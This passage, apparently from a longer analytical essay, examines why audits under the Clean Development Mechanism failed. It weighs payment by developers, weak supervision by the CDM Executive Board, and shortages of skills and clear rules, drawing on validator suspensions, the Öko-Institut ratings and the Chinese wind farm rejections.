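The CDM Executive Board's *TÜV SÜD Industrie Service GmbH Modalities of the Suspension* gives two grounds for suspending the firm. The first is that assessors concluded TÜV SÜD had given some projects a positive opinion despite having concerns about their additionality. The assessors had returned to check whether the firm had carried out earlier corrections, and looked into a number of projects it had withdrawn. The firm's attempts to correct the problem did not satisfy the Board, which doubted whether TÜV SÜD could deliver a sound opinion free of "undue pressure". The second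 ground is that TÜV SÜD let staff qualify for a technical area after three months' work experience in it, which the Board considered too little.

TÜV SÜD had a hearing and appealed. The appeal panel concluded that the firm had not substantiated the questions it raised. The panel also did its own review and made recommendations, which the Board said went beyond the panel's mandate. The Board did not publish those recommendations with its decision, so it is unclear whether they would have helped TÜV SÜD. By October 2010 the Board had widened the grounds on which validators could appeal and had let them contest every negative recommendation by the Accreditation Panel, according to the CDM Executive Board's *Annual report of the Executive Board of the clean development mechanism* (2010).

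The findings at DNV and SGS could have come from an honest but disorganised firm, but it is harder to find an innocent reason for TÜV SÜD to approve projects whose additionality it doubted. A validator was supposed to settle its doubts before it gave a positive opinion. A senior colleague may have overruled one employee's doubts for good reasons, or the firm may have found the rules so unclear that it left borderline projects for the Board to decide. However, the Board had heard TÜV SÜD's explanation before it made its decision.

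The Board said that the approvals cast doubt on TÜV SÜD's ability to resist pressure, but it did not find that a developer had applied any, or say where pressure might have come from. Schneider told DW that the violation was likely the result of the auditors' conflict of interest, which is the most natural reading. Pressure from a TÜV SÜD manager worried about sales would fit the payment argument as well as pressure from an angry client. But a host government that wanted a dam built could also have pressured the firm, and paying auditors differently would not have prevented that.

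TÜV SÜD had withdrawn these projects itself, so it seems to have had second thoughts, and the projects cannot have earned credits from those requests. The case therefore looks less like one of a firm selling its approval. But the Board did not say whether assessors had found similar doubts in the files of projects that TÜV SÜD had not withdrawn, which would have done more damage.

The Board also did not say how many projects were involved or which ones. In July 2010, CDM Watch urged it to publish the validation reports. Without them, nobody outside the Board and the firm can tell whether TÜV SÜD had noted a minor reservation or had plainly concluded that a project would go ahead without credits.

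The Board gave TÜV SÜD six months to make corrections and ordered it to analyse the root cause of the problems so that its future work would be independent. It lifted the suspension on 30 July, after 126 days, longer than either DNV's or SGS's suspension. The CDM Executive Board's *Fifty-fifth meeting report* (2010) schedules a follow-up assessment within three months but does not record what root cause the firm had found. After the suspension, developers continued to hire and pay TÜV SÜD.

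### No comparison group

None of the non-conformities at DNV or SGS refers to payment. Schneider and Mohr reviewed the Board's reasons for all four suspensions and found recurring problems with staff competence, missing evidence of technical review, and poor internal checks. Staff competence was a problem in all four cases. At first sight, this counts against the argument that payment by project developers weakened audits.

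But the assessors could hardly have reported payment by developers as a non-conformity, because a non-conformity is a failure to meet an accreditation requirement, and the rules required developers to hire the validators. When the CDM Accreditation Panel reviewed validators' independence in September 2009, most of the threats it discussed came from their other business, such as developing or financing projects, or advising and training developers. It proposed banning validators from auditing any client for which they had done such work. The panel conceded that a validator hired by the Board would be free of "potential temptations", but it recommended that developers continue to do the hiring.

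Developers paid every CDM validator, so it is hard to test whether this weakened audits, because there was no group paid by somebody else for comparison. Schneider and Mohr found that, among the five validators with enough projects to rate, the share of each one's projects that the Board registered without asking for changes ranged only from 30% to 39%. They took these small differences as a sign that the problems went beyond individual firms. Axel Michaelowa, a carbon market consultant who wanted to regulate auditors' rates, agreed, telling DW that TÜV SÜD was no worse than the others and that the Board could have suspended almost all of them on the same grounds. A shared conflict of interest would explain this pattern, but so could the unclear rules that all five validators worked under and the small pool of experts they hired from.

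Some validators did better than others under the same payment arrangement. The CDM Executive Board's *Fifty-third meeting report* (2010) records that the Board closed a spot check of TÜV NORD and confirmed its accreditation at the same meeting where it suspended a rival, TÜV SÜD. Payment by developers evidently did not prevent a firm from passing a spot check, but this is weak evidence about the firm's opinions because spot checks dealt largely with staff and procedures. TÜV NORD's rating was also low, a D, although it was the best of the five.

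Validators had themselves terminated or rejected 437 applications, according to River Resource Hub. The figure does not separate projects that failed the audit from those that ended for other reasons, such as a developer running out of money. Still, it is evidence against the claim that validators approved every project their clients submitted. The model allows for such refusals, because a validator gains nothing by approving a project whose flaws the Board is likely to catch or one from a client with no more work to offer.

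The payment argument does not fit the timing of the DNV case well. In 2008 developers were waiting for validators, and DNV was the busiest validator. A firm with more work than it can handle has little reason to fear losing a client and no need to cut its prices. DNV's weak records and overstretched experts look more like the result of growing too fast. The argument fits 2010 better, when developers had many more firms to choose from, although the Board did not say when TÜV SÜD had given the opinions to which the Board objected.

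### Reputation as a check on auditors

Auditors replied that the conflict of interest did not affect their judgement, because a wrong assessment would lead the Board to demand a time-consuming review and would damage the validator's reputation. Kim Carnahan of the International Emissions Trading Association, a trade body whose members include auditors, told DW, "They're not going to try to fudge their work."

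This reply is partly convincing, because a review delays the client's project as well as embarrassing the validator. A developer with a sound project should therefore prefer a firm whose reports the Board trusts. In the model, a careless validator would also lose clients, so a bad approval would do it more harm. Schneider and Mohr partly accepted this reasoning. They hoped that a low rating would damage a validator's reputation and so encourage it to work harder, and that developers would use the ratings when choosing a firm.

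A developer whose dam would be built even without carbon credits has reason to avoid a strict validator, which will refuse the project, and hire a lenient one, which at least gives it a chance of registration. That chance may have been good, since the Board rejected 7% of the 915 projects approved by validators that Schneider and Mohr examined. The Board presumably rejected doubtful projects more often, but for this developer any chance of registration is better than certain refusal. A reputation for strictness therefore attracts the developers who least need scrutiny and sends the others to a competitor.

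Reputation also depends on information, and developers had little of it. The first ratings of validators appeared only in May 2009, and the 2010 ratings were so close together that developers had little reason to switch. DNV said it had lost no clients because of its suspension. TÜV SÜD also stayed in the business and has since announced its accreditation to audit projects under the Paris Agreement's new UN crediting mechanism.

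## The argument that the regulator supervised too weakly

Companies in many industries pay their own auditors, so payment alone may not explain why the CDM's audits were deficient. Another explanation is that the Board supervised validators too weakly. If it had inspected them often, published its findings and penalized bad audits heavily, validators would have had good reason to risk disappointing a client. The founding rules gave the Board the power to inspect and suspend validators and to make them replace credits. By mid-2010, however, it had carried out only 11 spot checks, had not finished its penalty policy after three years, and had never made a validator replace a credit.

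### Green's study of 752 projects

Green tried to measure how well the Board controlled the validators in the years before the suspensions. For all 752 projects that validators submitted for registration between December 2004 and June 2007, she coded whether the Board registered the project as it stood, asked for changes or opened a formal review. She also coded the Board's reasons for the formal reviews. She assumed that the Board cared most about additionality, so she treated a dispute over emissions or baselines as more serious than one over paperwork. Most of the reasons for reviews were of the more serious kind. She left out decisions on issuing credits because the Board had formally reviewed only six such requests and refused two.

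The Board raised objections to 144 projects, just under a fifth of the total, and nearly two thirds of these needed only minor changes. Green gives inconsistent figures for how many projects the Board refused, with 20 in one place, 27 in another, and elsewhere a percentage that works out at 24. Any of these would be only about 3% or 4% of the projects that validators had approved.

The largest validators had low refusal rates, from 1.7% for TÜV SÜD to just over 4% for SGS. The Board refused four of the 40 projects from the French firm Bureau Veritas and two of the 14 from AENOR, a Spanish standards body. Green points out that the large firms may have done better audits or had more practice at presenting projects to avoid a review.

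Throughout the study, a low rate of disagreement between the Board and the validators could mean either that the audits were good or that the Board was not looking closely. Green acknowledges that there is no ideal rate of review and that nobody can know how many non-additional projects got through.

She concluded that the Board's oversight appeared to be working "reasonably well", given its limited staff and money. But she found little evidence that its "police patrols" were working. Political scientists use this term for a supervisor's routine inspections, and "fire alarms" for problems that somebody else reports. No project participant in the CDM had asked for a review, and nobody had used the channel for complaints about validators.

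The Board relied on a small team of outside experts to help it examine projects. In 2008 the team had 32 members, and each review needed one of them. On 1 July that year, 43 projects were under review or waiting for one. That was only one or two cases per member, but the team also advised the Board on other requests. Green expected some projects to get a cursory look or none at all. The Board had already started to register some projects on condition that the developer made corrections, partly because it could not fully review each one.

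A second firm usually verified each project after registration, so it was well placed to report errors in the original validation. But the three largest firms mostly checked each other's work. SGS and TÜV SÜD verified 80% of the DNV-validated projects that had reached verification, and DNV and TÜV SÜD verified 96% of the SGS-validated ones. A firm that exposed a rival's mistake could expect closer scrutiny from that rival in return. Green found that this gave the firms a reason to be lenient with one another, but did not find that they were.

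### Eleven spot checks

Schneider and Mohr counted 11 spot checks in the CDM Executive Board's meeting reports up to mid-2010. The Board had ordered them case by case, each after a project review found a major problem. The 2009 version of its *Procedure for accrediting operational entities by the Executive Board* also allowed a spot check after a change of ownership or key staff, a recommendation from the Accreditation Panel, or a formal complaint from another validator, a campaign group or a member of the public, but did not require the Board to act in any of these cases.

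Until November 2008 the Board kept the names of the firms secret. Schneider and Mohr list DNV, JCI, KEMCO, SGS, TÜV NORD and TÜV SÜD as the six firms it checked after that. If each had one check, the Board had ordered five other checks at firms it never named. A developer choosing a validator in 2007 could not have known whether the Board had doubts about any of the candidates.

The assessors' full reports stayed secret even after the Board began naming firms. When the Board suspended a firm, it published a short explanation. When it did not, as with TÜV NORD, the public learned little more than that the firm had kept its accreditation. Schneider and Mohr saw no good reason for this secrecy, because the expert panel on methods for calculating emission cuts published its recommendations on individual cases. A validator might reasonably object to the publication of its clients' confidential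 data or of a finding it had not yet had a chance to answer. To address such objections, Schneider and Mohr proposed splitting the Accreditation Panel's meeting reports into a public part and an internal part.

They were also astonished that Bureau Veritas, which had the lowest rating of the five large validators, had not been spot-checked in recent years. It may have been one of the unnamed firms spot-checked before November 2008. Even so, it is hard to see why the Board would inspect TÜV NORD, the highest-rated of the five, before Bureau Veritas.

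The Board had other ways to inspect validators. Under the 2009 procedure, besides the renewal visit, assessors had to visit each firm at least once during its three-year accreditation. The visit had to last at least two days, normally with a team of two.

Assessors also checked a firm's work on selected projects. For validation, the secretariat (the climate convention's permanent staff) chose from projects that the firm had already submitted, so the firm could no longer improve its audit. For verification, assessors watched the site visit, so the secretariat chose the project before the audit began and told the firm. A firm with only one good hydropower expert could then make sure to send that person.

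DNV's case is probably the best example of weak supervision. DNV validated hundreds of projects before the Board objected to the way it assigned experts to audits. The Board had accredited DNV, so the Board's own assessors had either missed this weakness or not considered it a problem.

### The severity indicator

In July 2007 the Board decided to develop a policy for dealing with validators' failings systematically. In December 2008 the treaty's member governments asked it to finish within a year. The Board agreed on a first concept in September 2009, a plan for carrying it out in December and some thresholds in March 2010. In July 2010, Schneider and Mohr found that the policy was still not fully working. The Board had scores for each validator from January onwards but had not published them, and it had not decided which penalties would follow from a bad score. The plan also omitted conflicts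 of interest and fraud, which the concept had listed as types of failing.

The main part of the policy was a score for the severity of a validator's mistakes. When the Board asked for a review of a project, the secretariat recorded each issue and gave it a weight. The CDM Executive Board's *Implementation plan of the policy framework to monitor performance and address non-compliance* defines the score as

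severity indicator = sum of the weights of all issues found / number of requests completed

Missing or inconsistent information had a weight of 1, skipping the site visit without justification had a weight of 4, and failing to notice that a project was not additional had a weight of 5. If the Board's own rules were missing or ambiguous, the weight was zero, so the error did not count against the validator.

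For registration, the Board set thresholds of 0.5 and 3.0. A validator that reached 0.5 had to analyse the root cause of its mistakes and correct them. At 3.0, the secretariat would propose a spot check to the Board. The first two rows of the table are Schneider and Mohr's examples, applied to a validator with 100 completed requests. The other two are invented and show how much the result depends on what reviewers find.

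| Mistakes by the validator | Sum of weights | Indicator | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers find an additionality error in 10 projects | 50 | 0.5 | Corrective action |
| Reviewers find an additionality error in 60 projects | 300 | 3.0 | Proposal for a spot check |
| Reviewers find an additionality error, a poorly checked minor input (weight 3) and an inconsistent document in each of 34 projects | 306 | 3.06 | Proposal for a spot check |
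| All 100 projects have an additionality error, but reviewers find only half of them | 250 | 2.5 | Corrective action |

A validator could therefore misjudge additionality in more than half of its projects before anyone proposed a spot check. The threshold seems to have been less lenient in practice, since a poor audit is likely to contain more than one mistake (third row). A more serious weakness is that the indicator counts only the mistakes that reviewers notice, so a validator's score could look acceptable because the Board was inattentive (fourth row).

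The Board was stricter with requests to issue credits, for which the second threshold was 1.5. A mistake with a weight of 5 in 30% of requests would be enough to reach it.

According to the plan, the thresholds were so high because the Board wanted to avoid "major and unmanageable disruption" at the start. It would base the first thresholds on validators' current performance and lower them over time, with "zero-tolerance" as the longer-term aim. This is understandable, because a strict threshold might have required spot checks at all the large validators at once, while thousands of projects were waiting. But the standard for acceptable work was then based partly on the performance of firms like DNV and SGS, which the Board had just suspended.

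The consequences of a bad score were also mild. The secretariat could only propose a spot check, and the Board did not have to agree. The member governments had allowed the Board to charge a validator for a review if the validator repeatedly broke the rules and the Board rejected the project, but the policy did not yet tie this or any other financial penalty to the thresholds. Schneider and Mohr wanted lower thresholds and automatic penalties, including fines, compulsory training and the replacement of credits. They also wanted the Board to publish the scores, which the governments had requested in 2008 but the plan had left for later.

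### The Öko-Institut ratings

If weak supervision was the main problem, audits should have improved once the Board began to suspend firms. Schneider and Mohr of the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, rated validators for WWF in May 2009, a few months after DNV's suspension, and again in July 2010, after three more suspensions. Comparing the two sets of ratings is an obvious way to check for improvement.

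The first rating, *A rating of Designated Operational Entities (DOEs)* (Schneider and Mohr, 2009), covered 900 projects submitted between April 2007 and March 2009, and the second covered 915 submitted between April 2008 and March 2010. Both left out projects that were awaiting a decision or that the developer had withdrawn. Nineteen validators submitted projects in the second period, but only five had the 40 decided projects needed for a rating.

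The method scores validators by the Board's decisions on their projects. A project earned 1 point if the Board registered it without a request for review, and lost a point if the Board rejected it. It earned 0.9 if the Board had questions but registered it unchanged at its first discussion. One round of corrections or a formal review reduced this to 0.6, and both together to 0.3. A project that went through a review and two rounds of corrections earned 0. A validator's score was the average over all its projects.

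In the 2009 rating, the Board had decided on 371 of DNV's projects. It registered 169 automatically and three unchanged after discussion. Another 136 earned 0.6 points, 36 earned 0.3 and two earned nothing, and the Board rejected 25. DNV's score was therefore

(169 × 1 + 3 × 0.9 + 136 × 0.6 + 36 × 0.3 + 2 × 0 − 25 × 1) / 371 ≈ 0.64

Schneider and Mohr converted the scores into grades, with an A for 0.94 or more and an F for below 0.50. The 2010 scores in the table come from Öko-Institut's *Climate assessors under scrutiny*.

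| Validator | 2009 score | 2009 grade | 2010 score | 2010 grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TÜV NORD | 0.66 | D | 0.66 | D |
| TÜV SÜD | 0.65 | D | 0.61 | E+ |
| DNV | 0.64 | F (automatic) | 0.58 | E+ |
| SGS | 0.54 | E | 0.58 | E+ |
| Bureau Veritas | 0.43 | F | 0.44 | F |

DNV's score fell between the 2009 and 2010 ratings, even though its grade rose from an F to an E+. The 2009 rating gave an automatic F to any firm suspended in the previous six months, including DNV, whose score alone would have earned a D−. The 2010 rating dropped this rule and marked suspensions separately.

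Between the two ratings, the share of projects that the Board registered automatically fell from 41% to 36%, while the share that needed corrections rose from 51% to 57% and the share rejected rose from 6% to 7%. The change between years was probably larger, because both ratings could include projects from April 2008 to March 2009. If each of the three years had about the same number of projects, the share registered automatically fell by around ten percentage points between the first year and the third.

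A validator's score depends on the Board's strictness as well as on the quality of the audits, so the suspensions may have helped even though the scores suggest they made no difference or made things worse. If audits improved a little while the Board became much stricter, scores would still fall. Schneider and Mohr thought the Board might have increased its scrutiny. The Board had also issued new guidance for validators, and it applied some of this guidance to projects they had already submitted.

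Comparing firms avoids part of this problem, because a stricter Board should have affected all of them. The scores of TÜV NORD and Bureau Veritas, which the Board had not suspended, hardly changed. DNV's score fell by 0.06 after its suspension, while SGS's rose by 0.04. The corrections SGS made during its suspension can explain little of that rise, because the Board reinstated SGS in December 2009 and the rating counted only projects that validators had submitted and the Board had decided on by the end of March 2010.

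The smaller firms' scores were also sensitive to single decisions. TÜV NORD had only 49 projects in the 2009 rating, so one rejection in place of an automatic registration would have lowered its score by 0.04. The differences in the ratings are too small to show whether the suspensions worked.

Schneider and Mohr's ratings of validators are weak evidence on whether the Board supervised well, because they are based on the Board's own decisions. The two acknowledged that those decisions were not always consistent. They considered judging validators by the audits themselves, but the published reports often contained too little information and sometimes only repeated what the project developer had written.

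### Signs of a stricter Board

There is good evidence that the Board became stricter from about 2007. In April of that year, the secretariat began to assess every request for registration systematically. Nearly all the projects in Green's sample had been submitted by then, and the Board registered 81% of them without intervening. The 2009 rating covers projects submitted from that April onwards, and the Board registered 41% of those without intervening.

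Most of the change probably came from the Board checking projects more closely, which suggests that it had missed a lot before. Audits may have become worse as the market grew, but they are unlikely to have worsened so much so quickly. If the Board had rejected 7% of Green's 752 projects, its rate in the later period, it would have rejected about 53 instead of 20 to 27. This is a rough estimate because the Board's rules had also changed in the meantime.

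The secretariat could check more projects because it had more money. *More Resources* (2024), a chapter on the secretariat's growing influence, attributes much of the steep rise in its staff and spending after 2007 to fees from CDM projects. Under the agreement between governments, the secretariat could spend these fees only on the CDM. It still had trouble hiring people with enough knowledge and gave a lot of work to consultants. As it grew, the secretariat also took over from outside experts and developers the job of developing methods for calculating emission cuts, and the methods probably became less cautious.

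The Board also clarified its requirements for validators. In November 2008 it adopted a manual on how to audit projects, and in July 2009 it adopted an accreditation standard that collected them all in one document. Before that, a validator could argue, as DNV did, that a requirement was unclear.

The four suspensions are further evidence of a stricter Board. A regulator afraid of the industry would have been very unlikely to suspend the industry's three largest firms within 16 months. But the Board had registered more than 1,100 projects before it suspended anyone, and it reinstated each of the three firms within about four months.

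The criticism of weak supervision therefore fits the years up to 2007 better than the period of the suspensions. The Board suspended no firms while it was checking little and four once it was checking more, so the number of suspensions is a poor guide to when the audits were worst.

### What became of the monitoring policy

In late 2010, the CDM Executive Board combined its rules on monitoring validators into a single procedure. Regular reports followed, including UNFCCC's *Sixth analysis report to the CDM Executive Board* (2014). By then the market had collapsed, and in November 2015 the Board put the procedure on hold because validators were submitting so few projects. According to UNFCCC (2020), the Board extended the hold in 2016 and early 2018, then ordered a revision in November 2018.

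The pause was arguably justified, because a score based on a handful of projects is weak evidence of a firm's performance. But the pause left the Board without systematic monitoring for more than four years, while validators continued to audit the remaining projects.

The CDM Executive Board's revised procedure, *Performance monitoring of designated operational entities*, took effect in June 2020. It weights each issue by its seriousness and past frequency. For a validator with at least three reviews in a period, it compares the result with the average for all validators. This should identify a firm that is much worse than the others but not a decline that affects all of them equally, although Schneider and Mohr had concluded in 2010 that the problems went beyond individual firms.

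Monitoring has continued since then, and its results include UNFCCC's *Tenth annual analysis report to the CDM Executive Board* (2025). The Paris Agreement's new crediting mechanism has a similar procedure, described in UNFCCC's *Performance monitoring of the Article 6.4 designated operational entities*.

Oeko-Institut (2022), an assessment by the institute behind the ratings, gave the CDM's auditing rules 13 points out of 13, with full marks for monitoring and sanctions. It considered the rules as they stood in June 2021, a year after the monitoring procedure came back into force. It assessed only whether the rules existed, not how often the Board applied them.

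### Liability for excess credits

The harshest penalty in the founding rules was the duty to replace excess credits, and Schneider and Mohr found that by July 2010 the Board had never imposed it. One reason was that the duty applied only after the Board had suspended the validator and appointed a second one to review the deficient reports. A validator that kept its accreditation did not have to replace any credits, however many excess credits its reports had supported.

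The CDM Executive Board suspended DNV, SGS and TÜV SÜD, so it could have appointed other firms to review their reports, but it had no procedure for doing so. A draft procedure drew objections, and the Board asked the secretariat to revise it further and to clarify "the scope and nature of the liability".

Validators had good reason to worry about an unclear liability, since a mistake about additionality could affect every credit a project had ever earned. Replacing 50,000 credits wrongly issued to one plant would have cost about €573,000 at the average 2008 price of €11.46. A validator facing such a cost might have refused to audit projects that were hard to judge, or charged far more to audit them.

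The fall in credit prices later made the penalty much less of a threat. By early 2013 a credit cost about €0.40, according to *More Resources*, so a validator could have replaced the same 50,000 credits for around €20,000. The penalty would have been highest when credits were expensive, which is also when developers had the most to gain from a lenient audit, but the Board had no procedure for imposing it in those years.

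## The argument that skills and rules were the main problem

Validators argued that the market had grown faster than the supply of qualified auditors, and that the Board's rules were late, vague and always changing. On this view, audits could fail even if nobody was biased or careless. This explains some of the record well, especially the Board's rejection of 14 Chinese wind farms, but not why DNV skipped its own internal audits.

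### The shortage of auditors

The CDM Executive Board received 490 requests for registration in the first eight months of 2009, according to *Status of Implementation of the 2009 CDM-MAP* (2009), a progress report on its management plan. By then it had 27 validators, but it had accredited 11 of them that year. New firms were slow to appear partly because, as Green notes, they had to acquire expertise before they could enter the market.

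Firms also struggled to keep the people they trained. In a blog post titled *Carbon Credits, Like People, Can Have Validation Issues*, the market commentator Queen (2008) wrote that carbon funds and banks were hiring auditors away at about the point when they could work unsupervised. According to Queen, a 25-year-old with three years of validation experience could compete with MBA candidates for a job at an investment bank. Queen gave no figures. But a firm that keeps losing experienced auditors will be tempted to promote whoever is left, which fits the assessors' finding that SGS staff had become approved experts mainly by taking part in earlier audits.

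The problem went beyond the suspended firms. In September 2009 the CDM Accreditation Panel (2009) was generally concerned about whether validators and applicants met the competence requirements. Its list of the remaining causes of the shortage included a lack of local expertise in some regions, the cost of meeting the accreditation requirements, and uncertainty about the market after 2012, when Kyoto's first round of targets ended. That uncertainty probably discouraged training, since a firm that began training a hydropower specialist in 2009 could count on only about three years of work for them.

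Schneider and Mohr proposed that the UN climate secretariat or another institution set online courses and exams for validators' staff. People who reviewed countries' greenhouse gas inventories for the UN already had to pass such an exam.

### What counts as a technical area

DNV's best argument at its hearing was about the requirement to match experts to technical areas within each sector. The firm had raised the issue a month before its suspension, when the Board asked for comments on a draft of new accreditation requirements. Writing on DNV's behalf in *Call for public inputs on draft Elaboration of CDM Accreditation Requirements*, Brinks and Lehmann (2008) said it was unclear how to divide sectors into technical areas and whether firms could manage this efficiently.

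At the hearing, DNV raised a similar objection to the standards already in force, but the CDM Executive Board replied that those standards did contain the requirement.

The Board was right that the requirement existed, but a year later there was still no agreed definition of a technical area. *Materiality and the Clean Development Mechanism* (Ritchie 2009), written for the auditing firm Lloyd's Register, listed the definition as a topic for a meeting of validators in Copenhagen. Each validator had developed a different system for judging competence. Copenhagen Countdown (2009), a blog that covered the meeting, reported that the validators would find it hard to agree because each already had its own concept, and that the Board's assessors might also differ in what they expected. According to UNFCCC, the Board later adopted a new accreditation standard that dealt with technical areas, after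 member governments asked for one.

This only partly supports DNV. A vague term explains why two firms would draw the boundaries between technical areas in different places, but DNV had not drawn any. Other validators had devised systems under the same rule, and SGS began defining technical areas in every sector within two months of its spot check.

### Late and changing rules

Governments had asked for the auditing manual in December 2006, but the Board did not adopt it until November 2008, the month it suspended DNV.

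Even the manual left out materiality, which is how large an error has to be before it matters. If a developer claims 50,000 tonnes of emission cuts and the threshold is 5%, the verifier can stop looking once it is confident that any remaining errors add up to less than 2,500 tonnes. The EU's emissions trading system had such a threshold. The CDM had none, so, as Ritchie pointed out, no rule defined how far a validator had to go in finding data or how deeply to analyse it.

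The DOE/AIE Forum, the validators' group, addressed the Board at the meeting where DNV was suspended. In its slides, *Relations with Designated Operational and Applicant Entities*, the forum listed materiality among the discussions postponed to a second version of the manual and called for "unambiguous guidance". It also listed the investment analysis of Chinese projects as an important issue of 2008, a year before the analysis became a public dispute.

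Validators complained that the rules changed during audits. According to Schneider and Mohr, the Board issued new guidance at nearly every meeting. It met seven times in 2009, and an average project took almost a year from public comment to a request for registration, so a validator could expect six or seven rounds of new guidance in a single audit. Some reviews happened because guidance was only just emerging when the validator submitted the project. One validator asked for a grace period, like the eight months that developers usually had when the Board revised a method for calculating emissions.

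Validators also complained to Schneider and Mohr that the Board and its secretariat were inconsistent, raising an issue with one project and ignoring it in another. Validators had an obvious interest in blaming the rules, but Schneider and Mohr, who were severe critics of the firms, agreed that some rules were missing or ambiguous, particularly on additionality.

The Board conceded this when it gave issues arising from unclear rules a weight of zero in its severity indicator. The share of issues with that weight would be the best available measure of how much unclear rules mattered, but the Board had not published that share or some other data by mid-2010.

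### Why the Board rejected approved projects

The Board's reasons for rejecting projects are the next best evidence. Schneider and Mohr found that it cited a failure to demonstrate additionality in about 80% of rejections. In about 60%, it considered key inputs to the investment analysis poorly supported. These inputs included electricity output, the prices of products and raw materials, and the cost of capital. The secretariat's analysis similarly found that additionality was a primary reason for 92% of the requests for review that concerned major issues.

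The dominance of additionality fits the argument about rules, because additionality was the requirement most open to interpretation. The poorly supported inputs fit it less well, because auditors don't need further guidance to know that they should check them. For example, in its *Review of the Project Activity "Dalian Tuchengzi Wind Power Project 30 MW"*, the CDM Executive Board rejected a wind farm that TÜV SÜD had approved, because the firm had not substantiated the assumptions about how much electricity the turbines would produce.

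Schneider and Mohr's interviews confirmed that manipulation of investment analyses was a key challenge. To catch it, a validator needs staff who can recognize an implausible figure, and it must be willing to confront its client. A rejection notice shows that the validator let the figure through, but not whether it failed to spot the problem or was unwilling to raise it.

### The Chinese wind farms

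The clearest dispute about a rule concerned the price of wind power in China. The National Development and Reform Commission, the government's planning agency, set the tariff that each wind farm received for its electricity. In 2009 the Board noticed that some tariffs were lower than those announced earlier or paid to similar projects. A lower tariff makes a wind farm less profitable, so the farm looks more in need of credits. The Board worried that China had cut its own subsidy and left foreign credit buyers to make up the difference.

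In December 2009 the Board rejected ten Chinese wind farms. In February 2010 it said that two of those rejections had been mistakes, according to Chestney and Szabo (2010). Murray reported in *CDM crackdown continues as board rejects fresh Chinese wind projects* that the Board approved 32 more and rejected another six at the same meeting. That leaves 14 rejections, about a fifth of all the rejections in Schneider and Mohr's two-year sample.

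The relevant rule dated from 2005 and was meant to keep the CDM from distorting government policy. If a country subsidised clean technology after 2001 (an "E-" policy), developers could ignore the subsidy when they argued for additionality, because governments might otherwise avoid green subsidies for fear of losing credits. If a country introduced a policy after 1997 that favoured dirtier technology (an "E+" policy), developers had to ignore it, so that no government could earn more credits by making its energy dirtier.

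A cut in a wind subsidy is hard to classify as either an E+ or an E- policy. The subsidy itself is E-, but cutting it favours coal, so Schneider and Mohr thought the cut might count as E+.

The choice could decide the outcome. In *Overcoming imperfections*, Morse and He (2010) analysed every Chinese wind project registered through 2009 and found that a tariff 11.35% higher would have made the average project non-additional. They also found that wind farms received about 1.5 times the average electricity price. The table applies these proportions to an invented wind farm that costs 100 to build and earns 9.15 a year for 20 years at the current tariff. The benchmark return is 8%.

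| How the Board treats the tariff | Price used in the test | Yearly income | Return | Additional? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The subsidy is an E- policy | Ordinary electricity price | 6.10 | 2.0% | Yes |
| Neither category applies | Current wind tariff | 9.15 | 6.6% | Yes |
| The cut is an E+ policy | Earlier tariff, 12% higher | 10.25 | 8.1% | No |

A validator could check every number in the developer's spreadsheet and still not know which row to use.

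The rejection notices show what the Board wanted from validators. According to the CDM Executive Board's *Review of the Project Activity "Huadian Kulun 201MW Wind Farm Project"*, the Board had asked DNV to say whether the tariff could count as an E- policy and, if not, to calculate whether the change in tariff had altered investors' incentives. DNV and the developer did neither. The CDM Executive Board's *Review of the Project Activity "Inner Mongolia Bayannaoer Chuanjingsumu Wind Power Project"* faults DNV for not supplying the same calculation. Bureau Veritas failed on both points two months later, according to the CDM Executive Board's *Review of the Project Activity "Heilongjiang Dongning Dajiazishan and Xidagang Wind Farm Project"*.

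The best evidence for the validators' side comes from Morse and He, who write that the Board itself had been unable to decide whether Chinese wind tariffs were E- policies. The Board was therefore rejecting projects partly because auditors had not answered a question about its own rule.

The calculation was a more reasonable request, but the validators did not provide it. They may have been unable to, because the planning agency based its tariffs on a "reasonable return" without disclosing what return it considered reasonable. Yet the Board approved 32 wind farms at the February meeting, so some validators had evidently satisfied the Board, unless those projects had never raised doubts about the tariff.

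Developers were confused too. EcoSecurities, a large developer with about ten Chinese wind farms awaiting review, believed that a project would pass if it was still unprofitable at the highest tariff ever used in its region. The company's Belinda Kinkead said the Board had rejected a couple of projects that took this approach, according to International Business Times' *Developers baffled by Chinese wind farm rejections*. A Chinese official called the Board's decisions "irrational, non-transparent and unfair", according to China Daily (2009). Reinforced Plastics' *CDM executive board turns against renewable energy development* reports that two trade associations complained that the Board had published no analysis to support its suspicions. All of these critics stood to gain from approvals, but their complaint about transparency was fair, since each rejection notice is a single paragraph.

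Morse and He found no sign that China had manipulated its tariffs. Prices had not fallen sharply, and the government's wind subsidies had grown from 314 million yuan in 2005 to 2,380 million in 2008. But their data covered only registered projects, which excluded the wind farms whose tariffs had worried the Board most. They also thought it nearly impossible to know whether China was taking advantage of the scheme.

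### Why a clearer rule would still leave room for judgement

The Board could have ended the confusion by choosing one row of the table, but either way the effect would have been bad. If the rule counted subsidies, countries that supported wind power would have lost credits. If the rule ignored them, the scheme would have paid for wind farms that the subsidies would have produced anyway. Morse and He call this the "offsetters' paradox", and Schneider and Mohr thought it might be impossible to solve.

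The investment test is also only an indirect way to judge what would have happened without the credits. It assumes that profitability determines whether companies build a project, which was doubtful in China. Large state-owned companies deliberately bid below the market price for wind contracts to meet government renewable energy quotas. Such a company might build a wind farm with a 6.6% return with or without credits. In that case, even an expert auditor with perfectly clear instructions would calculate the return correctly and approve a project that was not additional.

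Schneider and Mohr wanted more objective criteria, such as how widespread a technology already was in the country. An auditor can count wind farms more reliably than it can judge a company's motives. But any cut-off would admit some projects that didn't need credits and exclude some that did. Whoever set the cut-off would be making the judgement instead of the auditor and, unlike the auditor, would not be working for the developer.

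### Missing records and skipped audits

Unclear rules explain why validators and the Board reached different verdicts on the same project, but not most of what the spot checks found. DNV did not follow its own internal audit plan, and it had no evidence that anyone had reviewed one of its validations. Only the finding on technical areas and DNV's objection about documenting its choice of teams depended on what the rules required.

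A shortage of staff explains these lapses better, since overworked people skip paperwork and internal audits first. But a shortage does not force a firm to take on more work. The gaps in contract review at DNV and SGS suggest that both firms accepted contracts without making sure they had the experts to fulfil them.

Validators presumably took on too many audits because each contract brought in a fee. This commercial motive differs from wanting to please the client with a favourable verdict. A validator paid by the Board for each audit would also earn more by taking on too many, so changing who pays would not remove the temptation.

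### Fees and time spent

In Lund's version of the payment argument, competition for clients drove down fees, and low fees led to unqualified staff and rushed audits. If she is right, the skills shortage was a result of the payment arrangement and not a separate cause.

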